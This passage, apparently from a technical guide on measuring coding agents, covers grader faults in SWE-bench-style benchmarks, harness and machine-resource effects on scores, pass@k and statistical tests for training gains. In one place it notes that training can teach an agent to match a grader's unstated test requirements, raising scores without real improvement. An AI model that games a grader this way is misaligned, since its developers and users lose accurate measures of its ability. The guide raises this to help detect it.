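| SWE-Bench Pro, public | OpenAI | engineers, on the same 286 | 249 | 34.1% |
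| SWE-Bench Pro, public | Aggarwal and Hu | two models, on all tasks | 258 | 35% |

The last column mixes definitions, since Aggarwal and Hu counted only tests that are too strict. They also measured their 4% error rate on clear cases in SWE-bench Verified, so their figure for SWE-Bench Pro is less certain. Even so, all five audits found far too many faults to ignore when the top scores on a benchmark are a point or two apart.

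### Stricter tests, looser tests and better descriptions

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) set out in *SWE-ABS* to make the tests in SWE-bench Verified reject more wrong patches. GPT-5 wrote additional tests for code affected by the gold patch, then loosened any that depended on the patch's incidental details. It then altered the gold patch to create versions that still passed the original tests. A majority vote of three model judgements decided whether each version was wrong, and GPT-5 wrote new tests to reject the wrong versions that the earlier tests had accepted.

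The researchers ran the new tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 highest-scoring submissions, all of which had passed the old tests. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%). In one Django task, the gold patch converts a database password to a string before handing it to another program. The original test used only a string password, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. A new test with a non-string password rejected them. It is debatable whether the new test exposes a bug or adds a requirement that isn't in the issue.

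Yu and colleagues inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks, found 53 tasks with tests tied to the gold patch, and revised or removed those tests. Excluding the 53 tasks reduces the rejections to 1,683, or 15.2%. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* notes that 53 is the number of tasks with bad new tests, not the number of correct patches that the revised tests still reject. It is therefore safer to say that the new tests reject 15% to 20% of the passing patches than to say that a fifth of those patches are wrong.

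Aggarwal and Hu loosened the tests instead. For tasks flagged as overspecified, they had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen only the test requirements that the task description doesn't specify. The gold patch still had to pass and the unfixed code still had to fail. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, 61% passed the loosened tests. Some of that increase comes simply from weaker tests, because 29% of failed patches also passed when they made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Some of the loosened tests were also too loose. One for a pylint task accepts any absolute path that names pylint, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`.

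The stricter tests lower the average score of the 30 submissions by 14.6 points, while the looser tests would raise the median submission's score by up to 9 points. We can't simply add these figures, because both depend on uncertain judgements about which patches are correct. But they suggest that a published score may be roughly right even though the grader is wrong about many individual patches.

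Dan and colleagues mostly edited the task descriptions rather than the tests, reasoning that weakening a test changes what the benchmark measures. When the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task. The work took 23 engineers 404 hours. Each task is listed once below, under the fault its main edit addressed.

| Fault in SWE-Bench Pro | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| The tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
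| The description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The description gives away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The tests check too little or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| The grading scripts or the container are faulty | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. For 223 of them, the only individual change was to the grading files, for example to stop a script from running the whole project's tests instead of only the relevant ones. Many of those tasks may never have produced a wrong verdict. The unstated requirements are better evidence of unfair grading, and a short addition to the description, such as an exact value or a function signature, was enough to fix most of them.

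### Whether the faults change the ranking

The earlier formula for the average reward also gives a benchmark score. With $c$ as the share of correct solutions, and $a$ and $b$ as the shares of correct and wrong ones that the grader accepts, it becomes

$$r = b + (a - b)\,c.$$

Suppose a grader accepts a fraction $a$ of correct solutions and a fraction $b$ of incorrect ones. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two agents, and $a$ is larger than $b$, the better agent still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. With $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.2$, agents that are right 70% and 60% of the time score 62% and 56%. The ranking can change only if the grader's mistakes favour one agent, for instance because that agent has memorised the names that Django's developers chose.

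The mistakes affect some submissions more than others. The five leading submissions lost between 12.0 and 16.6 percentage points under the stricter tests of Yu and colleagues. The leader dropped from 78.8% to 62.2% and fell from first place to fifth, while the second-placed system moved to first. In Aggarwal and Hu's test, the 30 submissions would each gain between 33 and 60 tasks if every newly accepted patch were counted as correct, and 28 of them would change rank.

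The number of submissions that change rank overstates how much stricter tests alter the ranking. UTBoost, an earlier attempt to strengthen the tests, lowered scores by an average of only 0.7 points, yet 24 of the 30 submissions changed rank. The top five had started within 2.4 points, or 12 tasks, of each other, so small corrections were enough to reorder them. Rank correlation, where 1 means the order is unchanged, is more informative. It was 0.98 for UTBoost and 0.82 for the stricter tests of Yu and colleagues, so the order stays broadly the same, but a lead of a few points may not hold.

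Changing the tasks as well as the grader can have a larger effect. Among six models that Cognition compares, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lead on both versions of FrontierCode. SWE-2 drops from third on version 1.1, with 50.0%, to last on version 2.0, with 23.9%. Version 2.0 has bigger tasks and stricter criteria, and either could explain SWE-2's drop.

The same formula applies to one agent before and after training. If $a$ and $b$ stay constant, a faulty grader only shrinks the measured gain, so a real gain of 10 points shows up as 6 in the example above. If training changes $a$ or $b$, for example by teaching the agent to reproduce unstated wording, the score can rise without any real improvement. To check for this, a developer can calculate the gain separately for tasks with suspect tests and for the rest. If most of the gain comes from the suspect tasks, the agent may only have become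 better at guessing the tests' unstated requirements.

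## Fixing the harness, the budget and the machines

Even with a reliable grader, one model can get very different scores on the same tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lists scores for one version of the model in eight harness configurations. On Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark, they range from 65.5% in OpenCode to 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent, a harness that gives the model only a command line. Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks, matters about as much. The mini-SWE-agent score is 74.2% at the highest effort and falls to 66.0% at a quarter of that effort. DeepSeek compares its 74.2% with 74.0% for Claude Opus 5, but this 0.2-point lead is far smaller than either of these differences.

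A score therefore describes a model in a particular harness, with particular limits, on particular machines. To compare an agent before and after training, a developer has to keep all three the same. Other people need to know all three to interpret or repeat the result.

### Versions, limits and crashes

Naming the harness is not enough, because harnesses change quickly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a finding that popular harnesses have more than two releases a day. Most of the changes affect the prompts, the tools or how the harness shortens long conversations.

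*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested the effect of shortening the conversation history. One configuration of a harness kept the full history, while another cut down old tool results as the model's context window filled up and also stepped in when the agent got stuck. With a very small window of 20,480 tokens, the second configuration raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. The effect is probably smaller in the much larger windows that most evaluations use.

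The maximum length of a single response can also affect scores. Liu and Han ran Qwen3.8-27B in three harnesses on 445 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and it scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two. In 34 attempts, a response reached the maximum length and OpenCode did not prompt the model to continue, and all but one of these attempts failed. Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, cut off responses in 52 attempts but prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit and reran 73 affected tasks twice, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That is six or seven more tasks per run, or about 1.5 points on the 445 tasks, so the limit seems to explain only part of the gap.

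Even fixed step and time limits can distort a before-and-after comparison, because training may make an agent work for longer. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model in the OpenHands harness, and the model's average attempt grew from 47 turns to 83. A limit of 80 turns would have cut off many more attempts after training than before. The developer should report how many attempts reached each limit, and can also set generous limits. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours for every task, so the strongest models rarely run out of time. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes did, and it used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5.

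The developer also needs a rule for scoring crashed attempts. Du and colleagues compared four training runs that started from the same model, so their first evaluations should have agreed. The four scores differed by up to 2.4 points when crashed attempts counted as failures, but by at most 0.8 when they were left out. However, if hard tasks crash more often, the tasks that remain after leaving crashes out may be easier. It is better to rerun an attempt when the machine or the model's server fails, and to count it as a failure when the agent caused the crash, for instance by deleting system files. The developer should write this rule down before seeing any results.

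Blocking internet access can also break a harness. OpenCode downloads a search program the first time it needs one, so Liu and Han had to install it in advance.

### Memory and processor limits

Anthropic ran the experiments in *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. The benchmark recommends how much memory and processing power to give each task. Anthropic's cluster killed any container that exceeded its allowance, even briefly, while the leaderboard's machines tolerated short excesses. As many as 6% of tasks were failing on Anthropic's cluster, mostly for reasons unrelated to the model's ability.

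Anthropic then ran the same Claude model in the same harness with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no cap. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% with strict enforcement to 2.1% at three times the recommended amounts, and to 0.5% with no cap. Up to three times the recommended amounts, the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway.

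Above three times the recommended amounts, the extra resources began to make the tasks easier. From there to no cap, the score rose by almost 4 points, although errors fell by only 1.6. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, about 2 points of the rise would remain. With more memory, the agent could install large libraries or run demanding tests that it couldn't before. In total, the score was 6 points higher with no cap than with strict enforcement.

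One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some language models start by installing Python's standard data science libraries, and if the memory limit is tight, the container runs out before they have written any code. Others implement the mathematics themselves, which needs much less memory. The limit therefore helps determine which approach scores better.

The threefold threshold applies to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and will differ on other benchmarks. Five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points on 227 SWE-bench tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state two numbers for each task, the resources a container is guaranteed and the level at which the system kills it. The two levels should be far enough apart to absorb brief peaks, but close enough that scores at each don't differ detectably. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources this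 way.

### A model's own harness or a neutral one

Companies tune their harnesses to their own models, so a model might do best in its maker's harness. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested this on 80 tasks from a private collection, 61 from private company codebases and 19 from programming contests held after the models' training cut-offs. Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's harness and GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's. Both also ran in deepagents, a neutral harness that works with models from different companies. Each combination of model and harness had two attempts per task.

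| Model | Tasks | Own harness (%) | Neutral harness (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | all 80 | 48.8 | 50.0 | −1.25 (−10.0 to +7.5) |
| Opus 4.8 | 61 repository tasks | 37.7 | 46.7 | −9.0 (−17.2 to −0.8) |
| Opus 4.8 | 19 contest tasks | 84.2 | 60.5 | +23.7 (+2.6 to +44.7) |
| GPT-5.5 | all 80 | 55.6 | 54.4 | +1.25 (−4.4 to +6.9) |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 repository tasks | 41.8 | 40.2 | +1.6 (−5.7 to +9.0) |
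| GPT-5.5 | 19 contest tasks | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The average differences are close to zero, but the intervals are too wide to show that the harnesses are equally good. For Opus, the small average combines large differences in opposite directions on contest tasks and other tasks. If half the tasks had come from contests, Opus's own harness would have led by about 7 points. Arjmandi chose this split after seeing the results, and GPT-5.5 doesn't show the same pattern, so the pattern needs a new test.

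The result for Opus also depends on how the study scored timeouts. After 20 minutes, the system stopped the agent and graded whatever patch it had written. Opus reached this limit in 32 of 160 attempts in the neutral harness, 11 of which passed, and once in Anthropic's harness. If timeouts had counted as failures, as an early plan for the study specified, the neutral harness would have scored 43.1% and Anthropic's would have led by almost 6 points. The machines used for the runs in OpenAI's harness also had less memory.

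Liu and Han give a better sense of scale because they compared changing the harness with rerunning the same one. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

No harness was best for every model, and even for one model the order could reverse. On these 45 tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On the other 445 tasks the gap was under 2 points, and in DeepSeek's own tests on the DeepSWE benchmark, OpenCode was almost 9 points behind. Settings such as reasoning effort may have differed between the two studies, but a harness's lead on one set of tasks does not reliably predict its lead on another.

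### Training in one harness and testing in another

*DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tests several trained models in four harnesses on SWE-bench Verified to see how much they depend on the harness they were trained in. The two trained models below were trained to imitate attempts recorded in OpenHands.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
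| Qwen3-32B, before training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| *Gain* | *+23.6* | *+21.0* | *−10.0* | *+29.6* |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, before training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| *Gain* | *+24.5* | *+19.2* | *+8.2* | *+6.4* |

(Scores are percentages. The OpenHands scores of the trained models are published results that the researchers did not rerun.)

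Thangarajah and colleagues emphasise how far scores drop outside the training harness. The Nebius model scores 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, but the untrained model also scores 11 points lower, so the gain from training is more informative than the score. The Nebius model's gain shrinks from 24.5 points to 6.4, which suggests that much of what it learned depended on the harness. SWE-Lego gains more in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. It collapses in OpenCode because OpenCode could not read the format of its tool calls, so most attempts contained no valid action. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use the model in OpenCode, but it is weak evidence of how well the model fixes bugs.

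For their reinforcement learning study, Le and colleagues collected attempts at SWE-Gym tasks through Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. They kept 183 tasks that had both passing and failing attempts, and trained on this fixed collection.

Their two versions of the model differed in how the method calculated the advantage. Suppose all eight attempts at a task in OpenHands pass and all eight in Aider fail. If the method compares attempts only within each harness, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If it pools the harnesses, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the OpenHands attempts get an advantage of +1 and the Aider attempts −1. The model can now learn from the attempts, but part of what it learns may be how to work in the way that suits OpenHands.

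Comparing attempts within each harness left 55.1% of them with zero advantage, while pooling them across harnesses left none. The extra signal did not detectably change the results. The choice of harness affected scores far more than training did: training added less than a point, while average scores across all versions of the model ranged from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. The study did not include a model trained in only one harness, so it can't show whether training in four helped.

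Du and colleagues obtained larger gains with a stronger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They trained it separately in three harnesses on the same 2,699 tasks, using its own new attempts rather than a fixed collection. On SWE-bench Verified, its score rose from 64.0% to 70.4% in OpenHands, from 62.4% to 68.2% in Claude Code, and from 57.2% to 66.6% in OpenCode. The post-training scores are the highest each run reached on the benchmark during training, so they are probably a little too high. Each version was also tested in the harness it had trained in, so the gains may include familiarity with that harness.

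Du and colleagues also compared KAT-Coder-V2.5-Dev, which another team trained, with the model it started from. It scored 3.4 points higher in Claude Code and 4.2 higher in OpenCode, but 0.4 lower in OpenHands. They take this as a sign that a gain can be specific to a harness. They may be right, but the differences are small. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that single-run scores on this benchmark can vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points with nothing changed.

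DeepSeek trained its model in several harnesses, including OpenCode, and interprets the eight scores at the start of this section as evidence that the model's skills carry over. OpenCode produced the lowest of those scores on DeepSWE, so training in a harness does not guarantee a good score there. Without a version trained in a single harness, nobody can tell how much training in several contributed. *HarnessBandit* (2026) describes a method for choosing a harness for each training batch, but its main result also comes from a harness that the model had trained in.

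A developer can estimate how much of a gain comes from familiarity with the training harness by repeating the before-and-after comparison in an unfamiliar one. Mehta and colleagues did this with two unfamiliar harnesses. If the gain is 8 points in the training harness and 5 in the unfamiliar one, about 3 points may come from familiarity, provided the runs are precise enough to distinguish 8 from 5. A trial on a few tasks beforehand will show whether the unfamiliar harness can parse the agent's tool calls.

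### One common harness or each model's best

Someone comparing models can run them all in one harness or run each in the harness that suits it best. CAIS runs every model in Terminus-2. This shows which model does better with the same tools and instructions, and keeps the companies' work on their own harnesses out of the comparison. But a common harness can suit one model better than another, so the comparison is worth repeating in a second harness.

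Running each model in its best harness shows which product does the job better. A company choosing between Claude Code and Codex needs to know this, and has little reason to care whether the model or the harness explains the difference. The developer has to choose each harness by a fixed rule, such as using the model maker's own, or by its results on other tasks. Trying eight harnesses on the benchmark and reporting the highest score would give a model an unfair advantage over a rival tested in only one.

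Testing a newly trained agent in the harness it will ship with measures the product, but a common harness that the agent did not train in is better for judging its skill. An evaluation can use both. For Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, a collection of difficult tasks, the builders tested candidate tasks with three models, each in its own command-line harness and in Terminus-2.

### A specification that another team can repeat

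Liu and Han's paper is a good model for reporting a run. It gives exact harness versions and limits, and lists the conditions that differed between harnesses, with a check on each. The specification below does the same for the invented bug-fixing agent from the discussion of benchmark choice. Its values are examples and would need adjusting for other benchmarks.

| Setting | Example entry |
|---|---|
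| Model | exact versions before and after training; temperature 1.0; reasoning effort high |
| Tasks | SWE-rebench, April to September 2026; task list and container identifiers attached |
| Harness | SWE-agent, exact release; system prompt, tool definitions and any local changes attached |
| Context | 128,000 tokens; the harness shortens old tool results above 100,000 |
| Single response | at most 32,000 tokens; the harness asks the model to continue if it reaches the limit |
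| Whole attempt | at most 200 steps and 40 minutes |
| Attempts that reach a limit | the grader scores the patch as it stands; the report gives the number for each limit |
| Internet | no connection except to the model |
| Machine | 2 processor cores and 4 GB of memory guaranteed; the system kills containers above 12 GB; processor type and number of simultaneous attempts stated |
| Crashes | if the machine or model server fails, up to two reruns, then removal of the task for both versions; if the agent causes the crash, a failure |
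| Schedule | four attempts per task, with both versions running on the same days |
| Published files | configuration files, transcripts and the result of every attempt, including crashes |

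## Scoring the runs and testing whether a gain is real

With the settings above, the finished runs give the developer eight pass-or-fail results for every task, four from the agent before training and four from the agent after it. The developer has to turn these results into a score for each version, then work out whether the difference between the scores is larger than luck would produce.

### Pass@1 and pass@k

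Pass@1 is the chance that the agent solves a task in a single attempt, averaged over all tasks. If one of four attempts at a task passes, the estimate for that task is 25%. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts passes. The standard way to estimate it comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. If the agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them pass, then

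$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The second term is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts that contain only failures. With four attempts and one pass, three of the six possible pairs contain no pass, so pass@2 is 50%. The shortcut $1 - (1 - 0.25)^2$ gives 43.75%, which is too low because it allows the same failed attempt to be drawn twice.

A related measure, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ attempts pass. Here are the three measures for an invented benchmark of four tasks with four attempts each:

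| Task | Passes | pass@1 (%) | pass@2 (%) | pass^2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 2 of 4 | 50 | 83.3 | 16.7 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 43.8 | 58.3 | 29.2 |

The gap can be wider on real benchmarks. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Together AI's DeepSWE agent ten times on SWE-bench Verified. Its pass@1 was 34.4%, its pass@5 52.9% and its pass^5 15.5%.

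Pass@5 is only useful in practice if somebody can tell which of the five attempts is right. Hidden tests do this on a benchmark, but a programmer with a new bug has no hidden tests, so pass@1 is the usual headline figure for coding agents. Pass@k still helps show what training changed. If pass@1 rises and pass@5 stays the same, the agent has probably become more reliable on tasks it could already solve sometimes, without learning to solve many new ones.

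In the formula, $n$ is the number of separate attempts by the agent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) warns against using the number of tests for $n$, since ten tests of one patch still count as one attempt.

### All or nothing, or partial credit

The usual rule that every required test must pass can hide a lot of progress. On one task from *IDE-Bench* (2026), three models passed 91.7% of the tests in each of five attempts but scored zero. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, four models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs, so an all-or-nothing score would barely separate them. With partial credit, they scored between 32.2% and 40.0%, and one model was clearly ahead of the other three.

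However, the share of tests passed is a poor measure of how much of the job is done. One missing requirement can cause one test to fail or sixteen, depending on how many tests check it. An empty patch also passes every pass-to-pass test, so a score that counts all tests equally gives credit for doing nothing. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* addresses the second problem by setting conditions that an attempt must meet regardless of how well it does elsewhere. For example, an attempt scores zero if the repository's own tests fail.

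There is also a case for strict scoring, because partial credit can overstate how useful a patch is, as when it implements nine of ten requirements but corrupts a database. *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior engineering work, fails an attempt that makes even one confident claim the work does not support, because a human reviewer who found such a claim would start to doubt everything else.

For a before-and-after comparison, it makes sense to choose the all-or-nothing score as the main result in advance and report partial credit beside it. Partial credit is most helpful when the agent solves almost nothing, because it can show changes that the main score misses. But a gain in partial credit may only mean that the agent passes 80% of the tests instead of 60%, without finishing any more tasks.

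### How uncertain a score is

The standard error describes how far a measured score typically lies from the true one. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, since the developer wants to know about the agent's skill and not about these particular tasks. With one attempt at each of $N$ tasks and a share $p$ solved, the standard error is

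$$SE = \sqrt{p(1-p)/N}.$$

A score of 60.1% on 731 tasks has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points. Its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 56.5% to 63.6%. A score of 25% on 20 tasks has a standard error of 9.7 points.

Part of this uncertainty comes from which tasks happen to be in the benchmark, and the rest comes from what the agent happens to do in each run. Bjarnason and colleagues show that a small difference between runs can change the result. In two runs on a Django task, a model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched more widely and solved the task.

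Temperature 0 is meant to make the model always pick its most probable next token, but small numerical differences in the computation can still make runs diverge. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a benchmark for web development, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail across two equivalent runs at temperature 0. Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's ability. With a minimal harness, Together AI's agent averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at 0.

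Running several attempts per task reduces the random error from the agent's behaviour, but not from the choice of tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, and the agent's chance of solving a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The standard error of the average score is 5.0 percentage points with one attempt per task, 3.5 with four, and 2.9 even with unlimited attempts. With four attempts, the correct method is to average the results for each task, then calculate the standard error from the 100 averages. Treating the 400 results as if they came from 400 different tasks would give 2.5 points, which is too low.

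Tasks can also be related. An agent that knows Django well will tend to do well on all the Django tasks, so 50 of them measure its general skill less precisely than 50 tasks from 50 projects. Miller gives a correction for such groups. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the correction made the standard error three times as large. Machine faults can also make attempts related. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of several attempts that all fail because of the same memory limit.

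### Comparing the same tasks before and after

A gain is the difference between two uncertain scores. If the two versions ran on different tasks, the standard error of the gain would be $\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$, which is larger than the standard error of either score. Dividing the gain by its standard error gives $z$. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if $z$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which corresponds to $p < 0.05$. The $p$-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least this large in either direction.

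When both versions attempt the same tasks, the developer can do better by comparing them task by task. Some tasks are easy for both versions and some are too hard for both, and neither kind makes the gain uncertain. Suppose that with one attempt each, the trained agent solves $g$ tasks that the untrained one failed and fails $l$ tasks that it solved. The gain is $(g-l)/N$, and its standard error is

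$$SE_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{(g+l) - (g-l)^2/N}.$$

Suppose an untrained agent solves 250 of a benchmark's 500 tasks and the trained agent solves 275, a gain of 5 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of 3.2 points and a $z$ of 1.6. If the developer instead compares the results task by task, and finds that the trained agent solved 60 tasks the untrained one failed and failed 35 it solved, the standard error falls to 1.9 points and $z$ rises to 2.6. This makes the gain significant without any additional runs.

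With several attempts per task, the same idea applies to the differences between the two versions' average pass rates on each task. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the SWE-bench Verified results of two models trained from the same starting point. An unpaired analysis found no meaningful difference between them. Pairing gave a $z$ of 1.7, and also averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions raised it to 3.5.

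Wang also compared large numbers of model pairs and found that, on many benchmarks, with one attempt per task, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of a single score. A developer can use this to estimate in advance how large a gain must be for a benchmark to detect it. To have an 80% chance of reaching significance, the true gain has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That is about 5 points for an agent that solves 60% of 731 tasks, and about 12 points for one that solves 31% of 113 tasks.

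Extra runs help most when the gain is small. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a developer needs about 9 runs of each version on SWE-bench Verified to detect a gain of 2 points, and about 36 to detect a gain of 1 point. These numbers account only for random variation between runs, so they apply only to testing whether the agent improved on the benchmark's 500 tasks. Showing that it improved on similar tasks in general requires more evidence.

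### Choosing the checkpoint on other tasks

Choosing a checkpoint, or saved version of the model, by its benchmark score inflates that score, just as on a development set.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested whether choosing the best checkpoint gives a real gain, using 75 training runs on mathematics and common-sense questions. They split the test questions in half, chose each run's best checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the run's last checkpoint. The chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used for choosing but only 0.05 points better on the other half, so almost all of the apparent advantage was luck.

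Choosing a checkpoint on separate validation questions avoids the inflated score, but it may not find a better model. With about 300 validation questions, the chosen checkpoints in the mathematics runs beat the last ones by an average of 0.01 points, with an interval from −0.33 to +0.35. The simplest rule that avoids inflating the score is therefore to decide before training starts to use the last checkpoint.

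These models learned by imitation. The last checkpoint is a riskier choice with reinforcement learning, which can become unstable. *Credit Where It Matters* (2026), a study of command-line agents, picks the checkpoint with the best score on validation tasks from the training collection, so a run that deteriorates late can still contribute an earlier checkpoint. It uses Terminal-Bench only to score the checkpoints already chosen.

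### A complete study: Kimi K2.7 Code on six benchmarks

Mehta and colleagues at Surge AI report enough detail in their study of 1,700 coding tasks to follow all of this through. They started from Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Of the training tasks, 1,000 require a change to a real repository and 700 require a result in a command-line environment. Experts wrote all the tasks, and each description states requirements that the hidden checks can grade individually.

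Training made one pass through the tasks, with eight attempts at each. It used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that calculates its update for each attempt as a whole instead of token by token, and updated only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on to the model. Training used the partial-credit reward described earlier, in a plain command-line loop modelled on mini-SWE-agent.

To avoid inflating the result, the researchers committed in advance to using the final checkpoint, tuned no training settings on the benchmarks, and reported every benchmark they ran. They also compared the training tasks with all six benchmarks and found no overlap. Four of the benchmarks (Datacurve's DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 3 and 4, and SWE-Marathon) came out after the researchers had collected the training tasks.

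Each result below comes from one attempt per task, except the untrained model's scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which other organisations published.

| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After | Gain in points (95% interval) | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-SWE-agent | 60.1% (439 of 731) | 64.8% (474 of 731) | +4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | mini-SWE-agent | 31.0% (35 of 113) | 43.4% (49 of 113) | +12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) | 0.055 |
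| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus 2 | 67.4% (60 of 89) | 82.0% (73 of 89) | +14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-SWE-agent | 1.4% (1 of 74) | 12.1% (8 of 66) | +10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-SWE-agent | 0.0% (0 of 66) | 7.6% (5 of 66) | +7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 5.0% (1 of 20) | 25.0% (5 of 20) | +20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) | 0.089 |

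(The counts for the two published scores are the nearest whole numbers of tasks.)

All six scores rose, but three of the six intervals include zero. The $p$-values are also not corrected for testing six benchmarks. A common correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.008, and none of the $p$-values is below that.

### The sums for single benchmarks

On SWE-Bench Pro, the trained model solved 35 more tasks, a gain of 4.8 points before rounding. The two scores have standard errors of 1.81 and 1.77 points, so the standard error of the gain is $\sqrt{1.81^2 + 1.77^2} = 2.53$. This gives $z = 4.8 / 2.53 = 1.9$, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level in a two-sided test.

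That calculation treats the two runs as unrelated, as Mehta and colleagues do throughout. They point out that this is cautious if the two versions tend to solve the same tasks. By Wang's rule of thumb, a paired standard error would be about 1.8 points, which would give a $z$ of about 2.6. The gain would be significant if fewer than about 320 of the 731 tasks had changed between pass and fail. That is likely, since in earlier comparisons even switching to a different model changed only about a quarter of the outcomes. But the paper gives only totals, so a reader can't check how many tasks changed. The benchmark's public tasks also come from only 11 projects, and correcting for that could increase the standard error.

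On SWE-Marathon, the gain from 1 to 5 of 20 tasks is suggestive at most, even with a paired test. In the best possible case, the trained model solved the one task that the untrained model had solved and four more. If training had no effect, each of those four changes would be as likely to be a loss as a gain, and the chance that all four would go the same way would be $2 \times (1/2)^4$, or 12.5%. Only 19 of the tasks were usable, because one needed a graphics processor that the researchers did not have, and they counted it as a failure for both versions.

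### Pooling the benchmarks

Several weak results can together provide strong evidence if they all point the same way, so Mehta and colleagues pool five sets of tasks. They include Terminal-Bench 4 but leave out Terminal-Bench 3, which had the larger gain, because Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3 and including both would count much of the same evidence twice.

They use the Cochran-Mantel-Haenszel test, which compares the two versions within each benchmark before combining the results, so that differences in difficulty between benchmarks don't distort the comparison. If training had no effect, the passes on each benchmark would divide about evenly between the two versions. The trained model solved 35, 14, 13, 5 and 4 more tasks than the other version on the five benchmarks, 71 in total, so it has 35.5 more passes than an even split would give it.

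For a benchmark with $N$ tasks and $m$ passes by the two versions together, luck gives this excess a variance of

$$\frac{m(2N-m)}{4(2N-1)}.$$

SWE-Bench Pro has 913 passes in 1,462 attempts, which gives a variance of 85.8. The five variances add up to 110.0, so the standard deviation is 10.5. The excess is 35.5, so $z$ is $35.5 / 10.5 = 3.4$ and the $p$-value is 0.0007. For the three benchmarks released after the researchers had collected the training tasks (DeepSWE, Terminal-Bench 4 and SWE-Marathon), the excess is 11.5, the standard deviation is 4.0 and $p$ is 0.004.

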